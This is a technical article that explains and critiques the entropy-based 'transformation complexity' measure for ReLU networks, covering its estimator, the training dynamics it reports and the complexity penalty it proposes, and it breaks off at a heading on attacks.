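# Transformation complexity of ReLU networks: the measure proposed by Quanshi Zhang's group

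## Gating states and the three complexity measures

Transformation complexity measures, in bits, how much a trained neural network's computation varies between inputs. A network built from ReLUs, the most common type of unit, applies a linear formula to each input, but not the same formula to every input. *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs* (2022) proposed the measure to describe what a network has learned, as opposed to the most complicated function its architecture could express. Jie Ren, Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Meng Zhou of Carnegie Mellon University and Shih-Han Chan of the University of California San Diego wrote the paper and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022. Their main practical finding is that networks with lower complexity tend to have a smaller gap between training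 and test loss, and better resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead them.

### How a ReLU network switches

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed activation function to every entry of the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, h), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any input, a ReLU unit is therefore either on or off. The gating state of a layer is the list of ones and zeros that records which units are on; other authors call it an activation pattern. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021), which proposes an entropy-based complexity measure, describes a ReLU network as "essentially a switching circuit".

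For a fixed setting of the switches, nothing nonlinear remains. Let σ₁ be the diagonal matrix with the first layer's gating state on its diagonal. Multiplying by σ₁ keeps the entries of the units that are on and deletes the rest, which is exactly what the ReLU does. A network with two hidden layers then computes

z = W₃σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out gives

z = Wx + b, where W = W₃σ₂W₂σ₁W₁ and b = W₃σ₂W₂σ₁b₁ + W₃σ₂b₂ + b₃.

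Additional layers only make the products longer. Here z is the output before any final step, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. After training, the layers' weights and biases are fixed, so W and b can vary between inputs only through σ₁ and σ₂.

For example, suppose a network with two inputs and two hidden units computes z = 3·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂). The formula becomes 3x₁ + 2x₂ when both units are on, 3x₁ when only the first is on, 2x₂ when only the second is on, and 0 when both are off. Each of these formulas applies in one quadrant of the plane. Each quadrant is a linear region, meaning a set of inputs that share one gating state across the whole network, so the network acts on them as a single linear map plus a constant. Gating states and linear regions correspond one to one, as *CantorNet* (2024) notes in its definitions.

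Different gating patterns can produce the same map. If the second unit's output weight were 0 instead of 2, there would still be four patterns but only two different formulas. Because the gating states determine the map, the variety of gating states is at least as great as the variety of maps. Ren and colleagues allow for this by saying that one "roughly" stands in for the other. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the network. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) merged regions with nearly identical linear parts, using small networks trained on compressed versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With two or three input dimensions, many patterns shared the same map. With ten or more dimensions and 50 units per layer, nearly every region had its own map.

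Researchers had counted linear regions long before 2022, mostly to establish how many an architecture could produce. That maximum grows exponentially with depth, but it can mislead. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that the average number of patterns in a freshly initialized network is at most the total number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. In their experiments, the bound stayed tight during training, even on memorization tasks that should increase the number of patterns. Transformation complexity also differs from a region count because it depends on a set of inputs as well as the network, and a region that contains many inputs has more weight than one that contains few.

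### Three measures

The weighting comes from entropy. If a variable A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy H(A) is minus the sum of p(a) log₂ p(a) over all a. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from knowing B, and it is symmetric, so I(A;B) = I(B;A).

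Let X be the input, Y its label, and Σ the combined list of gating states from all layers. Ren and colleagues define three quantities.

H(Σ), the entropy of the gating states over the inputs, is the transformation complexity itself. It is zero both for a network whose units are always on, which is a linear function, and for a network whose units are always off, which outputs a constant.

I(X;Σ) is the part of that entropy which the input accounts for, H(Σ) − H(Σ|X). In an ordinary trained ReLU network the input determines every gate, so H(Σ|X) = 0 and the measure coincides with H(Σ). The two separate only when the network contains random operations. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is one such operation, and the sampling step of a variational autoencoder, a network that draws its internal code at random, is another. (The formal definition of a gate also covers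 dropout masks and max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each patch, but the experiments analyze ReLU layers.)

The label-relevant complexity, I(X;Σ;Y), equals I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Σ), which can be rearranged as I(Σ;Y) − I(Σ;Y|X). When the input determines the gating states, the second term is zero and the complexity equals I(Σ;Y), the amount by which knowing the gating states reduces uncertainty about the label. This amount cannot exceed H(Y), which is about 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes, however large H(Σ) becomes.

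Gates can correlate with the label even in a network that has not learned the task, so Ren and colleagues go too far in describing this third quantity as the complexity of transformations that the network uses for inference. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* demonstrates such a correlation on an artificial problem with seven classes of points in the plane. A network with three hidden layers of 25 units, trained on randomly shuffled labels, reached only 15.9% accuracy on the true labels, but its gating states carried 2.433 of the possible 2.639 bits about them. The classes occupy separate areas of the plane, so almost any fine partition separates them. If every sample has a region to itself, the measured information automatically equals H(Y).

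Janik and Witaszczyk (2020) had already defined the first of the three measures in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*. They defined complexity as the entropy of on/off patterns, for a layer, for a whole network, and as a sum over layers. Their definition was motivated by circuit complexity in quantum physics, which counts the elementary operations in a computation. Because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map, they reasoned that only the switching should count. Ren and colleagues do not cite this work. They add the split by input and label, and the use of the entropy as a penalty during training.

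### Why gates and not activations

The information bottleneck had already brought information theory into the study of neural networks. It describes learning as a trade-off in which a hidden layer with activations Z should keep little information about the input, I(X;Z), while keeping what it needs about the label, I(Z;Y). Ren and colleagues carefully distinguish I(X;Σ) from I(X;Z), which looks similar.

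The better argument for using gating states is that a layer's activations vary for two reasons. The activations are Z = Wx + b, where W and b combine all the layers up to that one. W and b change between regions, and x varies within a region. Slightly brightening one pixel will usually change Z but will often leave every gate as it was. Gating states therefore isolate the changes in W and b, which are what the complexity measures are meant to capture.

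Zhang's group also argues that X and Y are independent given Z because Z contains everything the network encodes, whereas the gates record only which entries are positive. This independence holds if Y is the network's own output. But the paper defines Y as the true label, in which case independence may not hold, because a hidden layer can discard information about the label that was present in the input.

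Another reason to prefer gates, perhaps the strongest, is that a layer of D gates has at most D bits of entropy, whereas I(X;Z) is typically infinite in a network without randomness and with continuous inputs. Any finite estimate of I(X;Z) in such a network therefore reflects the analyst's choice of bins or added noise. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* makes a similar case for the label side of the bottleneck, and Janik and Witaszczyk also chose entropy partly to avoid estimating mutual information between a dataset and a hidden layer. However, estimating H(Σ) for a large network has its own problems.

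The 2026 paper also derives the exact relation between the two approaches. If Σ now stands for the gates up to and including the layer in question, then

I(Z;Y) = I(Σ;Y) + I(Z;Y|Σ) − I(Σ;Y|Z).

The middle term is the information that position within a region gives about the label. The last term is the label information lost when different regions produce the same activations. Either term can be larger, so neither I(Z;Y) nor I(Σ;Y) bounds the other. In narrow networks trained on MNIST digits, the gates carried about 0.95 bits about the label at the first layer and about 2.0 bits at the third, while an estimate of I(Z;Y) stayed at roughly 2.7 to 2.8 bits throughout. So in the early layers, much of the information about the digit lay in the position within regions, and deeper layers shifted more of it into the gates.

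### The three properties and what they compare

Ren and colleagues prove three properties that, in their view, make the measures trustworthy. All three are short consequences of standard rules.

The label-relevant complexity is never negative in a network without random operations, although information shared among three variables can be negative in general. The input determines the gates in such a network, so I(Σ;Y|X) = 0 and the complexity equals I(Σ;Y), an ordinary mutual information, which cannot be negative. The result also holds with ordinary dropout, because the masks are drawn without using the label and I(Σ;Y|X) is still zero.

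The second property is that complexity increases with the number of gating layers. By the chain rule, H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B|A), so adding layer l+1 to the first l layers adds H(Σ_(l+1)|Σ_1,…,Σ_l), and the conditional entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. The same step works for I(X;Σ), which equals H(Σ) here. For the label-relevant version the increase is I(Σ_(l+1);Y|Σ_1,…,Σ_l), also at least zero. (The paper's appendix prints this last inequality the wrong way round in its heading; the proof underneath is correct.)

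The third property is that the entropy of the gates between an intermediate layer and the output never increases as the starting layer moves deeper. Starting one layer later removes Σ_l, which lowers the entropy by H(Σ_l|Σ_(l+1),…,Σ_L), or leaves it unchanged if that term is zero. Zhang's group interprets this to mean that complexity decreases through the network, with deep features needing simpler transformations than shallow ones to produce the output.

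The inequalities prove less than that reading suggests. They hold for any list of discrete variables, such as the results of coin tosses, and for untrained networks as well as trained ones. They compare a longer list of layers with a shorter one inside the same network, so they do not imply that a network with twenty layers has higher complexity than another with ten. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, some deep networks are simpler than shallow ones. Ren and colleagues also plot the third property for a network with ten gating layers during training on MNIST. The property guarantees the order of the true entropies, so the plot is best seen as a check on the estimator.

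### Complexity and entanglement

The paper's central theoretical claim links the complexity of a layer to its entanglement, TC(Σ_l). This is the total correlation of the gates, a measure of how far they are from being statistically independent of one another. Formally, it is the average of log₂ [p(σ_l) / (p(σ_l,1) · … · p(σ_l,D))], where the numerator is the probability of the whole pattern and the denominator is the product of the probabilities of the individual gates. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives two averages. The numerator contributes −H(Σ_l), and the denominator contributes the sum of the entropies of the single gates. Call that sum C_l. Then

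H(Σ_l) + TC(Σ_l) = C_l.

The entropy of a single gate is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), where a is the gate's activation rate, the share of inputs for which it is on. The entropy peaks at 1 bit when a is one half.

Ren and colleagues present this equation, in the paper and in their conference slides, as a proof that complexity and entanglement are negatively correlated. But the equation follows from the definition of total correlation and holds for any set of gates, whether or not they belong to a neural network. It implies a negative correlation across networks only if C_l is about the same in all of them, which depends on their activation rates and has to be tested empirically.

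An example with two gates and four equally likely inputs shows both the trade-off and its failure. The inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Labeling A assigns 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the labels are 1, 1, 0, 0. Labeling B assigns 1 when the two signs agree and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Gating states for the four inputs | Activation rates | C | H | TC | I(Σ;Y), labeling A | I(Σ;Y), labeling B |
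|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10, 01, 00 | ½, ½ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11, 11, 00, 00 | ½, ½ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11, 11, 11, 11 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, one gate follows x₁ and the other follows x₂. The gates are independent, and their four patterns give 2 bits of entropy. In the next row, both gates follow x₁, so the second copies the first. Entropy falls by one bit and entanglement rises by one bit. This trade-off is exact because each gate is still on half the time. In the third row, large biases keep both gates on for every input. Entropy is zero, and so is entanglement, because two constants are independent. Complexity has fallen without a rise in entanglement, since the activation rates have changed.

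The paper states more loosely that C_l is roughly constant if the *average* activation rate of the layer settles at a certain number. In the bottom row, the average is one half, as in the top row, but C is 0 instead of 2. For C to be the same, the rates have to match gate by gate, or at least their entropies have to add up to the same total.

The third measure is useful because a fall in the transformation complexity H(Σ) does not by itself show whether the gates have lost information about the label. The label columns show both cases. Under labeling A, H(Σ) halves from the top row to the second, but the gates still determine the label completely because the lost bit was irrelevant to the task. Under labeling B, the same merger removes all the information the gates had about the label.

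To test the relation, Ren and colleagues used MNIST to train 21 copies of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and 21 multilayer perceptrons, which have only fully connected layers, each copy starting from different random weights. They then estimated complexity and entanglement in the third and fourth gating layers of these networks, and in the third gating layer of 21 copies of ResNet-20, which has connections that skip layers. In the resulting plot, entanglement falls as complexity rises.

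This is weak evidence for anything beyond the identity. The experiment could have established only that the models had similar activation rates. The authors state that they did, but do not report how similar the rates were or give a correlation coefficient. Both estimates are also computed from distances between gating states. With a common distance scale, the two formulas contain the same term with opposite signs, so some negative relation is built into the plot.

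Janik and Witaszczyk offer better evidence that the trade-off matters in practice. They trained ResNet-56 on image datasets of increasing difficulty and found that complexity in its top block of layers rose with difficulty. This could happen because individual gates moved closer to being on half the time, or because the gates became more independent. The average activation rate was close to one half on every dataset, including the easiest, while total correlation as a share of the summed single-gate entropies fell clearly as the tasks became harder. They concluded that the rise came mostly from independence. An average can hide differences between gates, as the bottom row of the table shows, but their entanglement measure divides by C_l, which partly corrects for this.

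Ren and colleagues extend the identity to the label-relevant complexity. Applying the derivation within each class and subtracting gives, for a network without random operations,

I(Σ_l;Y) = (C_l − C_(l|Y)) − (TC(Σ_l) − TC(Σ_l|Y)),

where C_(l|Y) is the sum of the single-gate entropies within a class, averaged over classes. A trade-off now requires C_(l|Y) to be stable as well. The authors report that networks with similar activation rates usually had similar values, except when there was very little training data or the layer was very close to the input or output. Similar rates do not guarantee it. Under labeling A the top two rows of the table have the same C, but C_(l|Y) is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, which is how entanglement can rise by a full bit with no loss of label information.

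Zhang's group describes one case where entanglement is bad for classification and one where it is good, both as intuitive illustrations without measurements. A two-layer network that has to classify complex images may fail to extract any meaningful feature. Its hidden units then remain as entangled as the colors of neighboring pixels, and accuracy suffers. In a large network such as the 16-layer VGG-16 trained on MNIST, the upper layers have far more channels than such simple digits require. Several channels end up representing much the same reliable feature, and the group counts this harmless redundancy as good for classification. Total correlation alone could not distinguish the two cases, but the label-relevant complexity might, as it does for the two labelings in the second row of the table.

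## Estimating the entropy, and what it shows during training

The entropy H(Σ) depends on the probability of every gating state. A single layer of 1,024 units has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states, so no dataset is large enough to estimate each probability separately. Ren and colleagues instead estimate the entropy by comparing the gating states of 2,000 random training images in pairs. All their findings about training and depth depend on this estimate.

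### The kernel estimator

Kernel density estimation is a soft way to count how many images share a gating state. Images whose states nearly match also count, but with less weight than exact matches.

1. Pass n = 2,000 images through the network and record the layer's gating state σⱼ for each image j.
2. For every pair of images, compute the squared distance ‖σⱼ − σₖ‖². The entries are zeros and ones, so this is simply the number of gates in which the two states differ.
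3. Convert each distance into a weight, exp(−‖σⱼ − σₖ‖²/2s²), which is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for distant ones.
4. For each image, average its weights over all 2,000 images, including itself. This average stands in for the probability of the image's gating state.
5. Take minus the logarithm of each average, and average the results over the images.

In one line,

Ĥ = −(1/n) Σⱼ log₂ [ (1/n) Σₖ exp(−‖σⱼ − σₖ‖²/2s²) ].

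The squared width s² determines what counts as a near match. Ren and colleagues set it to κ·Var(Σ), where Var(Σ) is the sum of a(1 − a) over the gates and a is a gate's activation rate. They use κ = 0.04 after convolutional layers, which have far more gates, and κ = 0.01 after fully connected ones.

In a fully connected layer with 1,024 independent gates, each on for half the inputs, every gate contributes ¼ to the variance, so Var(Σ) = 256 and s² = 2.56. Two states count as nearly the same only if they differ in a few gates. The weight is 0.82 for states that differ in one gate, 0.38 for five, and 0.02 for twenty. Two randomly chosen states differ in about 512 gates, which gives a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰.

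The same holds for other layers, because two random states differ on average in 2·Var(Σ) gates, which gives a weight of e^(−1/κ) at that distance. For a weight of at least one half, the number of gates in which two states differ must be at most 0.7% of that average in a fully connected layer, or 2.8% in a convolutional one.

### A ceiling of 10.966 bits

For any network, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ n, where n is the number of images, because each image matches itself with weight 1 and so the average in step 4 is at least 1/n. With 2,000 images, the estimate in the example above would be 10.966 bits, although the true entropy is 1,024 bits.

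Ren and colleagues report this value, 10.966, for the third layer of a normally trained LeNet, in a table that compares ordinary with adversarially trained networks. If even two of the 2,000 images had shared a gating state, the estimate would have dropped by 0.001 bits and rounded to 10.965. Every image therefore had its own state, and the estimate reflects only the sample size. The layer's true entropy could be 11 bits or several times that. The layers of the normally trained residual networks in the same table are below the ceiling, with values between 2.7 and 6.8 bits.

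The appendix is also wrong to present the formula as an upper bound on H(Σ), because the formula underestimates H(Σ) on average. Suppose mⱼ images share the gating state of image j. Each contributes a weight of 1, and all other weights are positive, so the average in step 4 is at least mⱼ/n. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the average of −log₂(mⱼ/n), which is the entropy obtained by counting identical states. That counted entropy underestimates the true entropy on average, because a finite sample misses rare states.

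Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017) proved the upper bound in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, but for a different quantity. They considered a mixture of distributions, such as one bell curve centered on each data point. For bell curves of equal width, the formula is an upper bound on how much information a draw from the mixture gives about which curve it came from. For gating states, the bell curves amount to random noise added to every gate, so the guarantee covers only the noisy states. Noise destroys information, so the estimate can be above the noisy quantity and still be below the entropy of the gates themselves. Kolchinsky and Tracey also state a ceiling of log N for N equally weighted components, and show that the estimate becomes exact when the components form tight, well-separated groups. The kernel estimate therefore equals the counted entropy when gating states are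 either identical or far apart.

A better formula would not remove the problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on entropy estimated from N samples cannot exceed the order of log N if it is to be reliable for every distribution. Doubling the number of images adds one bit to the ceiling, and using all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, would raise it only to 15.6 bits. If X is defined as the 2,000 sampled images, as an appendix does, the ceiling is a true maximum and not an error, but the complexity then describes the network on those images alone.

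To defend the estimator, Ren and colleagues varied κ and recomputed the complexity of a multilayer perceptron with 11 fully connected layers, trained on MNIST. Varying κ changed the scale of the values but not the trend during training, and they conclude that a fixed κ allows fair comparison between networks. This is reasonable evidence about trends in that network. But the ceiling is log₂ n for every κ, so varying κ cannot reveal it. A fixed κ also does not fix the width, which depends on the activation rates. If the rates in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.1, s² would shrink from 2.56 to 0.92, and a difference of two gates would count for about as much as a difference of five or six did before. They say that they verified the estimator's "high accuracy", but the appendix they cite only compares κ values and does not test the estimator against a known entropy.

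### Counting regions instead

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (October 2026) estimates I(Y;Π), where Π is the gating state of all layers up to the one under study. It does this by counting instead of using a kernel. I(Y;Π) is the same quantity as the label-relevant complexity, although the paper does not cite Ren and colleagues.

The procedure needs one forward pass for each of N held-out samples. Samples with identical gating states go into the same region, and a table records n(y,ω), the number of samples with label y in region ω. With n(y) and n(ω) as the totals for each label and each region, the estimate is

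Î = Σ (n(y,ω)/N) log₂ [n(y,ω)·N / (n(y)·n(ω))],

summed over all the occupied cells of the table. There is no width to choose. On 75 small networks the results correlated closely with those of three established estimators (r between 0.89 and 0.92), which shows that the methods agree but cannot rule out a bias they share.

The counting estimate also saturates when each sample has a region to itself. Suppose four images, two from each of two classes, each occupy their own region. Every image contributes ¼·log₂(4/2), so the estimate is 1 bit, the full entropy of the label, and swapping labels between images doesn't change it. The 2026 paper therefore reports occupancy, the number of occupied regions divided by the number of samples, with every estimate. The counts are informative when occupancy is low, because most regions then hold several samples, but the estimate has saturated when occupancy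 is near 1.

Even small networks reach saturation. With MNIST images compressed to ten numbers and 10,000 test images, networks with three hidden layers of 7 units had an occupancy of 0.12. Occupancy rose to 0.74 at 15 units per layer, 0.95 at 25 and 0.998 at 50. Standard statistical corrections did not help. Above an occupancy of 0.9, one of them (Miller–Madow) subtracted 5.4 bits on average and produced negative information, while the other three left the estimate within 0.07 bits of H(Y). Repeating the experiment does not reveal the bias either, because the estimates varied least between training runs where they were most biased. The spread between runs fell from 0.148 bits at occupancies below 0.05 to 0.025 bits above 0.3.

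The kernel version of label-relevant complexity, I(Σ;Y), behaves the same way. It subtracts the average entropy within each class from the entropy over all images. When no two states are close, the entropy over all n images is log₂ n and the entropy within a class of n(y) images is log₂ n(y), so the estimate equals the entropy of the labels in the sample, H(Y). For the LeNet layer at 10.966 bits, the estimate would have to be at or very near H(Y).

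Such saturation is common. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) computed the share of samples whose region already holds another sample. This share was close to zero for nearly all the trained networks they examined on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including VGGs and residual networks. Single layers are less affected. In a perceptron with five hidden layers of 40 units, almost every image had its own state in the first layer, but images increasingly shared states toward the last layer. Estimates for one deep layer are therefore safer than estimates for the whole network.

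The 2026 paper's remedy is to merge regions that apply nearly the same linear map. Two regions merge if the same units are active in the layer under study and their matrices differ, relative to the matrices' average size, by at most a tolerance ε. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) proposed something similar after finding that region density, which gives all regions equal weight, is a fragile measure for large trained networks. Merging by map suits the purpose better than the kernel's count of differing gates, since one gate with large weights can affect the map more than fifty with tiny ones.

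Merging works only where there is redundancy to remove. With MNIST images compressed to ten or more numbers and ε = 0.5, merging brought the estimate 0.27 to 0.43 bits below H(Y) in networks of width 15, but at most 0.07 bits below at width 25 and 0.004 at width 50. Changing ε from 0.3 to 0.5 moved the estimate by up to 0.3 bits. Merging also doesn't reliably reveal when a network has learned nothing. Training on shuffled labels lowered the merged estimate from 1.83 to 1.10 bits in a network with layers of 5 units, but only from 2.36 to 2.33 bits with layers of 25. The 2026 paper leaves convolutional and residual networks, the types that matter most for Ren and colleagues' results, to future work because nearly every data point in those networks has its own region.

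### How complexity changes during training

Ren and colleagues tracked complexity over the course of training and found different patterns in different architectures.

In most plain stacked networks, such as multilayer perceptrons and LeNets, both H(Σ) and the label-relevant complexity first fell and then rose. In the example Zhang's group examined most closely, the minimum came at epoch 55 of 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The group suggests that random initial weights switch gates on and off arbitrarily, that early training removes this noise, and that the network then builds the more complex transformations it needs. The group later developed a similar two-phase account of training.

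The ceiling cannot make the estimate fall, so the dip is a real change in the measured states. It may have been deeper than it looks if the untrained network started at the ceiling. Other methods also find the dip. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted exactly how many regions a straight line through the input space crosses, a method that uses no kernel and is not limited by the number of images. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the count decreased slightly early in training and then recovered. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same fall and recovery in an upper bound on the number of regions around individual points, including random ones. However, both experiments lasted 20 epochs and their dips came much earlier than epoch 55, so they support the shape of the curve more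 than its timing.

The meaning of the rise is less clear. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that regions grow while a network learns general patterns and shrink when it starts to memorize individual examples. Ren and colleagues interpret the same stage as the learning of useful information. The accompanying rise in label-relevant complexity does not settle which interpretation is right, because a finer partition raises that estimate even when the labels are shuffled. The rise may also reverse later. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which the number of regions near the data dropped sharply in the last phase of training, as adversarial robustness increased.

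In residual networks, complexity rose from the start and then leveled off. VGG-16, which has no skip connections, did the same on Pascal VOC and CelebA, so skip connections cannot be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues infer that noisy features have little effect on residual networks early in training. The ceiling on the estimate could explain the leveling off more easily than the dip, since any capped quantity that keeps growing will appear to level off. The values of 2.7 to 6.8 bits for single residual layers count against that explanation, but the entropy of the whole network is at least as large as that of any layer. A plateau near the ceiling of 10.97 bits would be weak evidence about the network, while one at 7 bits would be informative. The label-relevant curve has to level off in any case, because it cannot exceed H(Y).

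The third pattern appears in variational autoencoders, where random sampling makes H(Σ) differ from I(X;Σ). Ren and colleagues attached a small classifier to the encoder and trained the model on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two measures gradually closed in the classifier's layers, which they interpret as the gates coming to depend more on the input and less on noise.

Two features of the estimate weaken this reading. First, both measures have the same ceiling, so they would converge if both approached it. Second, Ren and colleagues estimate I(X;Σ) by turning the sampling off and applying the entropy formula to the resulting gates, which is not the same as subtracting H(Σ|X) from H(Σ). For example, a gate's input might be slightly positive for half the images and slightly negative for the rest, with sampling noise large enough to swamp the difference. The gate then opens with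 probability close to one half for every image, so I(X;Σ) is almost zero. With the noise off, the gate opens for exactly half the images, and the method gives 1 bit, equal to H(Σ). The measured gap is therefore zero, although noise almost entirely determines whether the gate opens.

### Depth and task difficulty

To find out whether harder tasks make networks more complex, Ren and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce the outputs of target networks, a procedure known as distillation. The target networks were untrained, with random weights and between 0 and 31 ReLU layers of 1,024 units. They turned grayscale CIFAR-10 images into lists of 1,024 numbers. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by the number of ReLU layers in its target network. The student networks had 6, 12, 18 or 24 ReLU layers of the same width.

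Among plain students, the deeper ones were more complex on easy tasks, but the shallower ones were usually more complex on harder tasks. Among students with skip connections, the deeper ones were always more complex. Their complexity grew with the difficulty of the task, then leveled off, and finally began to decline. Ren and colleagues call this the ceiling of a network's complexity.

An experiment on 2,000 images can measure at most 10.966 bits of entropy. Even the smallest student has 6,144 gates, so its entropy could be much higher than that. This limit could create the plateau and compress the differences between students near the top of the range, but it could not create the decline or, by itself, reverse the order of deep and shallow students.

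The kernel width could do so in principle. For a layer of ten independent gates, each on half the time, with all 1,024 patterns equally common, the estimate with κ = 0.01 is 10 bits, which is correct. If we add a layer of 1,000 gates that all copy the first gate, the true entropy is still 10 bits, but the variance grows about a hundredfold and the kernel widens with it. Differences in the other nine gates then hardly affect the estimate, which falls to 2.2 bits even though adding gates can never lower the true entropy. This case is extreme, and in the ten-layer MNIST network the estimates did keep the right order. But if deep plain students have many redundant gates, part of their apparent simplicity could come from the estimator.

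A simpler explanation for the decline is that the students failed to learn the hardest tasks. Ren and colleagues do not report how closely the students matched their targets, and a student that outputs roughly the average answer for every image needs very few gating states. The depth of a random network is also an uncertain measure of difficulty. If the deepest task networks gave similar outputs for all images, a nearly constant student would match them well. Comparing the students' final errors with the error of a constant answer would distinguish these possibilities from a real limit on complexity.

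## The complexity penalty and its links to generalization and robustness

Ren and colleagues suspected that trained networks are more complex than their tasks require, so they added the entropy of the gating states to the training loss to favor networks with fewer and more common gating patterns. They then tested whether the simpler networks overfit less and resisted attacks better.

### How the penalty works

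Training minimizes

L = L_task + λ Σ_l H(Σ_l),

where L_task is the ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy for classification, and λ is the weight of the complexity penalty. The penalty adds up the entropies of single layers. This sum is at least as large as the joint entropy H(Σ), because it counts variation that two layers share twice.

Computing H(Σ_l) requires the probability of each gating state. The kernel estimate would be of little use here, since a batch of 128 images caps it at 7 bits. Ren and colleagues instead train an energy-based model alongside the main network. It assigns each gating state σ the probability

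p(σ) = q(σ) · exp(f(σ)) / Z.

Here q(σ) is the probability the state would have if all the gates were independent. The function f, a six-layer convolutional network, outputs a number that raises or lowers this probability, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If f were zero everywhere, the penalty for a layer would be C_l, the sum of its single-gate entropies. A well-trained f accounts for the entanglement between gates, which brings the entropy below C_l.

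Training raises f for the gating states that real images produce and lowers it for states generated by the energy-based model. The method generates these states with Langevin dynamics, which starts from an initial guess and repeatedly takes a small step toward higher probability, with random noise added. These steps treat gates as continuous numbers, but real gates are either 0 or 1, so the fit is approximate.

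Another obstacle is that a gate jumps from 0 to 1 and its derivative is zero everywhere else, so training can't use the derivative to adjust the weights. The researchers therefore replace the gate with sigmoid(βh), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the unit's input h passes zero. The ReLU then becomes h · sigmoid(βh), the Swish function. For every batch, they first update the energy-based model with the main network fixed, and then the main network with the energy-based model fixed. An image whose gates form an improbable pattern adds more to the loss, so the second update moves its gates toward more common patterns.

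The extra model makes training slower. On one graphics card, the time per epoch rose from 21 to 85 seconds for a residual MLP (a multilayer perceptron with skip connections), from 64 to 218 seconds for ResNet-20, and from 68 to 105 seconds for ResNet-34.

### Loss gap and test loss

Ren and colleagues applied the penalty to the last four gating layers of five networks: a residual MLP, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 trained on ten classes of Tiny ImageNet. As λ increased, H(Σ) and the label-relevant complexity usually fell, and so did the loss gap (test loss minus training loss). Six repetitions with different starting weights supported the same conclusions. Among the residual MLPs, the correlation between complexity and loss gap was significant where complexity was high.

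The test loss also dropped significantly as λ increased. This matters more than the smaller loss gap, because a network that gives every image the same class probabilities has almost no gap while doing equally badly on the training and test sets. But test loss can fall without any prediction changing. If the probability a network gives to the correct class of a misclassified image rises from 0.001 to 0.05, that image's contribution to the cross-entropy falls from 6.9 to 3.0, and the network may still misclassify it. Zhang's group reports losses but not accuracies for the penalized networks, so the penalty may only have made them less overconfident.

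The group also compared its penalty with L1 and L2 penalties, which penalize the absolute values and the squares of the weights, respectively. They trained 20 residual MLPs with each penalty, over a wide range of λ. The complexity penalty was better at reducing complexity while keeping the classification loss low, but some advantage was to be expected because it optimizes almost exactly this. It would be more useful to compare the test error of each penalty at its best setting.

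All these networks are small, and they were not especially accurate without the penalty. ResNet-20 reached 81.75% on CIFAR-10, and the deeper ResNet-32 only 79.76%. A penalty can help more when a network overfits heavily, so the benefit could shrink with better training methods.

Other groups' results give mixed support to the idea that simpler networks generalize better. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained networks to memorize randomly labeled digits. The more digits a network had to memorize, the longer the density of linear regions near the data kept rising, which fits a link between complexity and memorization. However, the density eventually fell even though random labels offer nothing general to learn.

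Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same small encoder in seven ways, three with labels and four without, and counted the regions on a plane through three images. They emphasize that the label-free methods need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. But the counts do not rank the networks well by accuracy. On MNIST, the label-free methods SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions (3,653 and 3,730), but their accuracies were 79.2% and 67.7%. Across all seven methods, networks with more regions tended to be more accurate, and the rank correlation works out at about 0.6 both on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. Seven networks are too few to establish a trend, and accuracy is not the loss gap, but one would not expect this result if simplicity reliably helped.

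A very low region count can also be a sign of failure. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed the part of SimSiam that stops it from producing the same output for every image, the number of regions fell to about 5% of its initial value within roughly 150 steps.

There is also no theoretical guarantee that lower complexity improves generalization. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* suggests that networks with a simple region structure should generalize well, but leaves an explicit bound on the generalization gap to future work.

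### Attacks on simpler networks

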